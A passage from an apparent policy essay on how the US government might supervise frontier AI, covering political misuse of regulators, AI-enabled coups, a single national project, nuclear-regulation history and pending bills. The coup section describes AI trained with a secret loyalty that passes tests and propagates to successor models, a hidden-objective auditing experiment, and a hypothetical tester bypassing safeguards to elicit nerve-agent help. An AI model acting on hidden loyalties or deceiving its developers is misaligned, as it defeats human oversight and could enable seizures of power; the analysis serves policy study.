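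A law can limit both kinds of error. It can require only a quick check of a model that closely resembles one already tested, and set the regulator a deadline for the rest. The regulator should have to justify any extension to a court or a senior panel. Automatic approval at the deadline would be reckless, because an understaffed office would end up approving the hardest cases before it had finished testing them. The law could also require the regulator to keep testing models after release, so that nobody treats the first result as final.

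### Punishing a disfavoured firm

A supervisor could also use safety powers for political ends. Thierer cites two examples from other industries. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump. The administration also used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. An AI regulator with a vague duty to protect "the public interest" could similarly press a lab to change how its model answers questions about politics. One federal court has already found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was punishment for criticism.

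The Constitution offers some protection. The National Rifle Association accused the head of New York's Department of Financial Services of pressing insurers to cut ties with it because of its support for gun rights. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such pressure, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that the official was immune from damages, seven years after the case began. The same department will house New York's new AI office. A lab could lose its customers in weeks, so it needs safeguards that work before the punishment does its damage:

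- The law should list the dangers that justify intervention, such as serious help with biological weapons, and forbid the regulator to act because of a company's opinions or a model's political answers.
- Officials who act against one model should have to test others of similar ability by the same standard.
- The regulator should give the lab written reasons and evidence. If the evidence is secret, a judge and lawyers with clearances can examine it.
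- Emergency orders should expire after a week or two unless a judge renews them.
- The people who test a lab's models should not pass its safety admissions to officials who are negotiating to buy from it.

Congress could also give the job to a commission whose members belong to both parties and serve fixed terms. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several such commissions while their lawsuits continued, so this protection is weak. A president cannot dismiss judges or members of Congress, so giving them part of the work would be safer.

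The government already has ways to hurt a lab, as the June export order showed. A law with these safeguards could therefore reduce political misuse, but only if it replaced the older powers. Congress would have to forbid officials to shut down a model on safety grounds under any other authority, because an official with a grudge would otherwise choose the law with the fewest conditions.

### AI-enabled coups

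Using AI to seize the state itself would be a much graver abuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. AI that could replace these people would remove that check.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly fill the army and civil service with AI that obeys only one person. The head of an AI project could train systems with a secret loyalty. These systems would behave normally in tests and build the same loyalty into the next generation of models, and the military would eventually buy some of them. Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

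They expect such an advantage to grow quickly once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after that. A project four months ahead could then have as large an advantage as ChatGPT had over GPT-2, which came out about three years earlier. It could also have an enormous workforce. By 2030 the largest AI company might have computers capable of 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if an AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of it.

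All this assumes AI far more capable than the models of 2025. Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high", but they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. A lab's chief executive could also install a secret loyalty in a model with no state involved, and outside supervision would make this harder to hide. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors who could only question the model did not find it, while those with access to its training data did.

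They therefore want more oversight, as long as no single person controls it. Developers should share test results and information about how they use their models with employees, outside auditors, several parts of the executive and legislators from all major parties. Governments should buy military AI from more than one developer, and no one person should be able to command enough of it to stage a coup. Oversight of this kind makes a coup less likely, but a supervisor that reports only to the president could make one easier, because the president would learn of new AI abilities before anyone else.

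### A single national project

Davidson and colleagues worry most about a government merging the leading labs into one project. If that project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have the skill to find a secret loyalty in its AI, and the AI might corrupt the project's own audits. The army and civil service would depend on a single supplier, so one hidden flaw would affect both.

There are also serious arguments for such a project, which Hadshar and Davidson examine in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race between Western labs. It could combine their computers and build a larger lead over China, which would give it time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. It would also have fewer systems to protect from thieves and could draw on the government's best security.

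Each of these benefits might be small. Regulation could slow the race between labs without merging them, and competing labs do some good when they inspect each other's models and publish safety research. China might respond by merging its own labs, and its spies would try harder to steal from the single project. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race between two bitter enemies can be about as dangerous as one between five milder rivals, so merging the American labs might help little if it left a more hostile race with China.

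Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure, but conclude that a single AI project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. The government could spread the benefits by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But the government could later reverse that policy, whereas competing labs have to sell their models to survive.

### The Manhattan Trap

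A state project could also provoke other states. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended trying to reach artificial general intelligence before China through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would defeat its own purpose. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that every government knows this.

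If advanced AI could give one state a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might steal its models, in which case the United States would gain little from its head start. If security was too good for them to steal the models, they might attack data centres or chip factories while they still could. A state that avoided or withstood these attacks would have built a system able to defeat the world's armies, probably in a hurry, and could lose control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country.

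Katzke and Futerman show why a government might race anyway. Suppose it thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. But the 20% depends partly on what China expects the United States to do, so both countries could do better by holding back.

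They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. A state can expect 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races, so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine.

Such a small amount of trust is enough because the payoffs make winning alone almost as bad as losing. If a government believed it could win safely, and valued winning alone at 12 instead of 2, it would do better to race whatever its rival did. Inspections would not change this unless they came with penalties for racing. Much therefore depends on whether leaders accept that winning would be dangerous for them too.

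The argument also weakens if superintelligence would not bring a decisive advantage, as Fearon's doubts about a safe first strike suggest. There would then be less reason to race or attack. But a mistaken fear can start a race. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the United States rushed to build the atomic bomb partly from fear of a German one, although Hitler had decided in June 1942 against rushing to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

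Katzke and Futerman argue against states racing to build advanced AI. Inspecting labs gives rivals much less cause for alarm than racing does, and a government that wants an agreement with China will need inspectors who can check what its own labs are doing.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once let a single agency build, promote and supervise a dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over from the Manhattan Project. The commission made nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations while protecting the public from the stations' hazards.

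These duties conflicted. In 1957 a study for the commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Scientists who updated the study in the mid-1960s found that an accident at one of the new, larger reactors could be much worse, but the commission did not release their work until 1973. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor. They expected the water to reach the core, but it did not. The commission went on licensing reactors under interim rules. At public hearings that began in 1972, several experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted those rules.

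The commission's leaders believed in nuclear power and had spent years persuading others to invest in it, so each warning looked to them like an obstacle. They may have been honest, but by the early 1970s few critics trusted their assurances, even the correct ones.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors and had no duty to promote them. In March 1979 it ordered five power stations to shut down because of an error in calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. But it had inherited many of the old commission's staff and habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island later that month, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived.

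The weapons plants went to a separate agency and then, in 1977, to the new Energy Department, which still supervised its own nuclear safety. At Hanford in Washington State, tanks leaked radioactive waste into the ground. Federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver in 1989, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Cleaning up the weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the sites, but it can only make recommendations.

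Self-regulation can work. The Navy's reactor programme also lies largely outside the civilian regulator's authority, and its safety record is excellent. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than thirty years, insisted on very high standards and personally interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors. Few agencies have a leader like Rickover, and none can be sure that its next leader will match him.

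A body that supervised the frontier labs but could not inspect DARPA's projects would leave the Pentagon to check weapons that it wanted to use. The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 created a similar gap, because it gave civilian reactors an independent regulator but left nuclear weapons work under the agency that ran it. Secrecy is a weak reason to exempt defence projects, since the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has used cleared staff to inspect secret plants for decades. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and overseeing an industry, because it tests AI companies' models and must also defend the industry abroad.

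### Where nuclear comparisons mislead

Nuclear history is a better guide to the institutions that control AI than to the technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that comparisons with nuclear weapons now dominate the debate on AI and are misdirecting policy. The energy secretary, for example, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She finds the comparison useful for highlighting the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of a lab can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Unlike a warhead, which does its damage at once, a model does damage later, through people who misuse it. Gibbons wants the government to have time to prepare for those threats.

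AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that governments can no longer hope to monopolise AI, because private companies are doing most of the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises fewer than a hundred power reactors, which change little from year to year. AI models can be copied onto a portable drive, and they change so quickly that a supervisor that took years over each licence would be assessing obsolete models.

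*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that comparing AI to nuclear weapons also encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the nuclear arms race. Someone who thinks of AI as a bomb may see only two choices, to build it first or to ban it, and overlook the inspections and repairs that make up most of a safety regulator's work.

### The safeguards premise 4 needs

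Most of the necessary safeguards are missing from the federal government's current arrangements:

| Safeguard | Main danger it reduces | In the United States now |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor belongs to no department that builds, buys or promotes AI | The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest | No: the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and CAISI must defend the industry |
| Its authority covers military projects as well as companies | Self-regulation by defence agencies | No |
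| Published thresholds cover only catastrophic dangers and apply equally to all developers | Capture and needless delay | No: the cyber threshold is secret |
| Orders come with evidence, and emergency orders expire unless a judge renews them | Political misuse | No: the June export letter gave no evidence and needed no judge |
| Several bodies see the test results, including legislators from all major parties | Secret loyalties and captured testers | Partly: Congress can ask for them |
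| Several developers remain independent, and no one person commands most military AI | Coups | Partly: several labs compete |

With these safeguards, premise 4 is plausible for a supervisor that tests models and can stop the most dangerous ones. Without them, giving the present supervisors more power could easily add more risk than it removes. The premise is hardest to defend for a single national project, because such a project would remove the independent developers that could help to check it.

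A president willing to ignore judges could ignore all of these rules. But such a president could also take over the labs even if there were no law on AI supervision. A supervisor required to report to Congress would at least make a takeover harder to hide.

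## Forms of state supervision now proposed

Members of Congress, two frontier labs and several researchers have proposed ways for the American government to supervise advanced AI. None of the proposals is law, and any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse. The proposals range from having officials measure how fast AI is improving to having governments build the most advanced AI themselves.

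### Measuring AI that builds AI

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 people signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Most signatories earn their living from progress in AI, which makes their worry more credible. But they asked for the means to slow down, not a slowdown, so signing put little burden on their employers.

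The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that responds to the statement, would tell CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. Tracking alone would not restrict labs, but officials who may one day want to limit this research first need a way to measure it. Even with unusually good access to Anthropic in 2026, METR could not be sure whether progress there had doubled in speed.

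### OpenAI's blueprint

On June 2, the day President Trump signed his order on frontier models, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block the release, which would remain the developer's decision. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

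*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written by Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through the blueprint provision by provision. Khan describes the proposed evaluator as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its faults. Khan thinks that publicity and the threat of lawsuits might be enough for most harms, but that neither can undo a catastrophe.

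The deadline rule makes this worse. If CAISI can test two models a month and developers submit three, after a year it will have tested 24 of the 36 models, and developers will have been free to release the other 12 without a finished test. Khan would give CAISI a limited extension instead, or tie its funding to its workload. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times what Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

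Khan also worries about the order in which the law's parts would take effect. The blueprint would override state laws on the same risks. Congress can do that at once, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for dangers such as loss of control, and in the meantime neither the states nor the federal government would have working rules. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

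The blueprint would benefit OpenAI by replacing the states' rules with an evaluator that could not stop the company. To its credit, the blueprint also calls for yearly outside audits and rejects blanket protection from lawsuits. Its requirements apply to companies but not to the government's own AI projects.

### The FRONTIER Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three congressional proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a quick change from September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden them.

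The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three more sponsors, two of them Republicans. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers above California's computing threshold and divides the larger ones by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

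- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor each year to check that it did.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI. A licensed private verifier must also judge whether its framework is good enough.

A lab that spent billions on training but had not yet sold anything could escape both groups.

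The licensed verifiers resemble the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. An under secretary of commerce would license them and could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair. This gives verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find. King, in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best*, praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the law, so that verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes. Khan's analysis of OpenAI's blueprint suggests the objection that officials could test the models directly, since there are only about five frontier labs and private assessors are useful when a government has too many companies to inspect.

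The verifiers would apply a lenient standard, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a company could remove an expected loss of $50 billion by spending $5 billion on safeguards. If the model's expected benefits were $100 billion, the company would meet this standard without those safeguards. A better standard would also require any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

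The text lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it would exempt ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with less computation each year, and the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including one used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

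The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A company that trained a model for the Pentagon would still have to manage its other risks, but its framework would not need to cover the Pentagon's lawful use of the model. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, since it sets no binding federal safety standards.

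### Review before release

Martijn Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent AI security review agency. The agency would review a model when a security concern arose, treat all developers alike, and have new legal powers to order remedies in proportion to the problem. Rasser also wants a path towards mutual recognition with allies, so that the United States might one day accept a review by Britain's institute, for example.

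He expects critics to say that industry would capture such an agency. He answers that something close to capture happened in June, when Amazon's report on Fable led to a shutdown even though no trusted public body had a standard process for checking the report. This is a fair criticism of the present arrangements, but it does not show that an agency would resist the labs' influence for long. His proposal covers frontier developers and does not address the Pentagon's own projects.

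Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model (Targeted News Service, December 3). Private verifiers would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Since the June shutdown, developers have been reluctant to release models without the government's agreement, and a licensing law could at least set out what they have to prove.

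A licence to release a model does not control what a lab does with the model before release. The lab could use an unapproved model internally to build a stronger one. Independent monitors inside AI companies could see such use, and Schiff called them one of the most promising ideas (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, September 2026).

### Limits on training and internal use

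The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would send government evaluators into the labs. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline in November and a fuller draft about two weeks later. Evaluators would test models before labs released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

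The draft would also let CAISI require a lab to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to its research. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips, but a lab with a fixed number of chips could still advance quickly as algorithms improve. Limits on capabilities would address the danger directly, but they depend on measurements that do not exist yet.

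Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, a long wait given how fast METR has found models to be improving. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, so the government would at first have little of the inspection needed to use that power well.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The announcement applies this principle to companies but not to the armed forces.

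Dario Amodei's November plan has much in common with the SAFE draft. Amodei runs Anthropic, which the law would regulate and which is preparing to go public. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his plan a lab that finished a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

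If a lab now takes six months between major models, the wait would lengthen that interval by at most a third to a half. The real delay would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the older model. The wait would first affect the leading lab, which may well be Anthropic at present, so this part of the plan is not obviously self-serving. Compulsory testing is more convenient for Anthropic, because a small rival would find it harder to pay for.

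Anthropic's position has also changed during the year. Khan notes that in June it proposed a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a release. In October the press published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Legislators would do better to judge Anthropic by the legislation it lobbies for than by its chief executive's essays.

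### A ban on superintelligence

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Someone would still have to decide which work comes too close to superintelligence, and developers do not know exactly what a training run will produce. If the ban applied only to companies, the Pentagon could still try to build superintelligence.

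### Soft nationalisation

The state can also gain control of the labs without passing a major law. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would probably not need to own the labs. Instead it would combine smaller measures and add to them as AI became more important to national security. Such measures, or "levers", can include:

- security rules for buildings and model weights, and background checks on staff
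- limits on who may use or buy a model
- contracts that tie a lab to military work
- government observers or directors on a company's board
- a "golden share", a small stake that carries a veto over important decisions

The U.S. government used several forms of supervision in 2026. In late June it decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos 5. It also arranged early access to new models for the NSA and tried to dictate the terms of a military contract. It has taken a golden share in U.S. Steel, but not in a frontier AI lab.

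Soft nationalisation builds up one measure at a time, as officials respond to each new worry with whichever power they have. The president and departments decide what each measure requires of a lab. This approach is quick and can be reversed, but nobody has to justify the measures as a whole. Congress might reasonably approve each one and still object to their combined effect. The measures also make labs partners in government projects without giving those projects an outside supervisor.

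### Nationalisation and public ownership

A US president would have difficulty ordering full nationalisation alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires fair payment for property the government takes.

In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an AI evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, says the programme should produce "data-driven options" for managing the risks. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the options for preventing or managing superintelligence include nationalisation. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a recommendation for permanent oversight, which could involve licences or a new agency.

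Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has argued since 2023 for a milder form of public ownership that he calls public AI. Public bodies would build models that anyone could use, and would answer to voters for how they built them. Private labs would continue to compete with them. Swiss public universities released a model of this kind, Apertus, in 2025. Schneier's main concern is that a few companies will otherwise control a technology on which everyone depends. Public AI addresses that problem better than it addresses catastrophic risk, because a public laboratory could stop work only on its own models. It would, however, train public servants in how to build large models, and a testing agency could hire them.

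### An allied project

Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes four institutions for frontier AI. Countries would regulate large training runs at home, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor how well they did so. Countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models through a public-private partnership.

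Belfield argues that an AI project run jointly by several governments would be safer and more legitimate than one led by a single state or company. The governments would have to agree on how to use its models, which would make it harder for one leader to misuse them. The partners would also have one set of secrets to protect instead of several. But governments that must agree on everything may be slow to stop a dangerous training run, and China could regard the partnership as an alliance to defeat it. Of all these proposals, Belfield's comes closest to binding governments, because inspectors from outside a country would check how it regulated AI.

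### A single government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a United States where the government already directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence. It identifies four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the dangers of such a project. This work is worthwhile even for people who oppose centralisation, because a government might centralise development in a crisis, with little time to plan.

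The leaders of a government project can relax its safety features when the project falls behind a rival, just as a company's leaders can relax its safety framework. The Atomic Energy Commission had safety staff, but its leaders still delayed releasing bad news about reactors. A centralised AI project would need inspectors who reported to Congress and had a legal right to halt training.

### One failed test under three regimes

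Suppose a very large developer has trained a model called Heron and plans to release it on day 30. On day 1, a tester gets round its safeguards and finds that Heron can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The developer thinks a new filter will solve the problem, but the filter has a flaw that nobody finds until day 45. Suppose also that all the rules are fully in force, and that CAISI has 30 days for its evaluation under OpenAI's blueprint, which does not specify a number of days.

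| Day | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAISI finds the danger and advises the lab to wait | An outside tester working for the lab finds the danger and tells the lab | Government evaluators inside the lab find the danger, and the Commerce Secretary blocks the release |
| 10 | The lab adds the filter, and CAISI begins to test it | The lab adds the filter and decides that Heron now meets its own framework | The lab adds the filter, and the evaluators begin to test it |
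| 30 | The deadline passes before CAISI has finished, and the lab releases Heron | The lab releases Heron and publishes a report on it | The tests are unfinished, and Heron stays in the lab |
| 45 | A member of the public gets round the filter. The lab reports this, and CAISI can advise it to withdraw Heron | A member of the public gets round the filter. The Secretary can suspend Heron, but may not know of the problem | The evaluators get round the filter, and the lab has to improve it |

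The government may not learn about Heron under the FRONTIER Act because of how the bill defines a "critical safety incident". An incident must involve tampering with or theft of the model's weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that most of these triggers do not require any harm, and that the bill cuts the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. But the definition does not cover a failed test or a broken filter that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone. The Secretary would have to hear about Heron from a verifier, an employee or the press.

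Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, CAISI would know about the danger from the first day but could not act on it. Officials might use export law instead, as they did in June.

Only the SAFE draft keeps Heron from the public throughout, and it probably keeps the lab's own researchers from using the model too. This depends on the evaluators being as good as the public at finding flaws. If they missed the flaw, Heron would be released with the government's approval. If the lab was right that the filter worked, and Heron was worth $100 billion a year to society, delaying its release by 15 days would have cost society about $4 billion.

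If Heron had failed its test in the first 18 months after the SAFE Act passed, the Secretary would have had only the emergency power, and no evaluators in the lab to say when to use it. If DARPA had built Heron, probably none of the three would have required the test on the first day.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What can be stopped | Reach over government projects |
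|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Progress in AI that builds AI | CAISI, which only measures | Nothing | None apparent |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Planned release of a highly capable model | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | Nothing | None apparent |
| FRONTIER Act | A developer's size and computing; an emergency | Private verifiers judge frameworks; the Commerce Secretary issues orders | Release and internal use, in an emergency | July text excludes risks from lawful federal activity |
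| Rasser's agency | A security concern about a model | The new agency | Depends on the remedy | None apparent |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | A Commerce regulator, using private verifiers | Release | None apparent |
| Amodei's plan | Risky training, or a much stronger model | The government, using outside tests | Training, and for 60 to 90 days the use of a new model to build the next | None apparent |
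| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned release or internal use | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Release, internal use and growth beyond set limits | None apparent |
| Ban on superintelligence | Work towards superintelligence | A new department | All such work | Unclear |
| Soft nationalisation | Each new security worry | The president and departments | Depends on the measure | Expands them without supervising them |
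| Schneier's public AI | A decision to fund it | A public body | Only its own models | Governs its own project |
| Belfield's partnership | Large training runs | Allied governments, with international monitoring | Training that breaks the rules, and chip imports | Partly: outsiders check each country's regulation |
| Centralised project | A government decision to take over frontier work | The project's leaders and the president | Anything the project does | Only through its own safety features, unless Congress adds an outside inspector |
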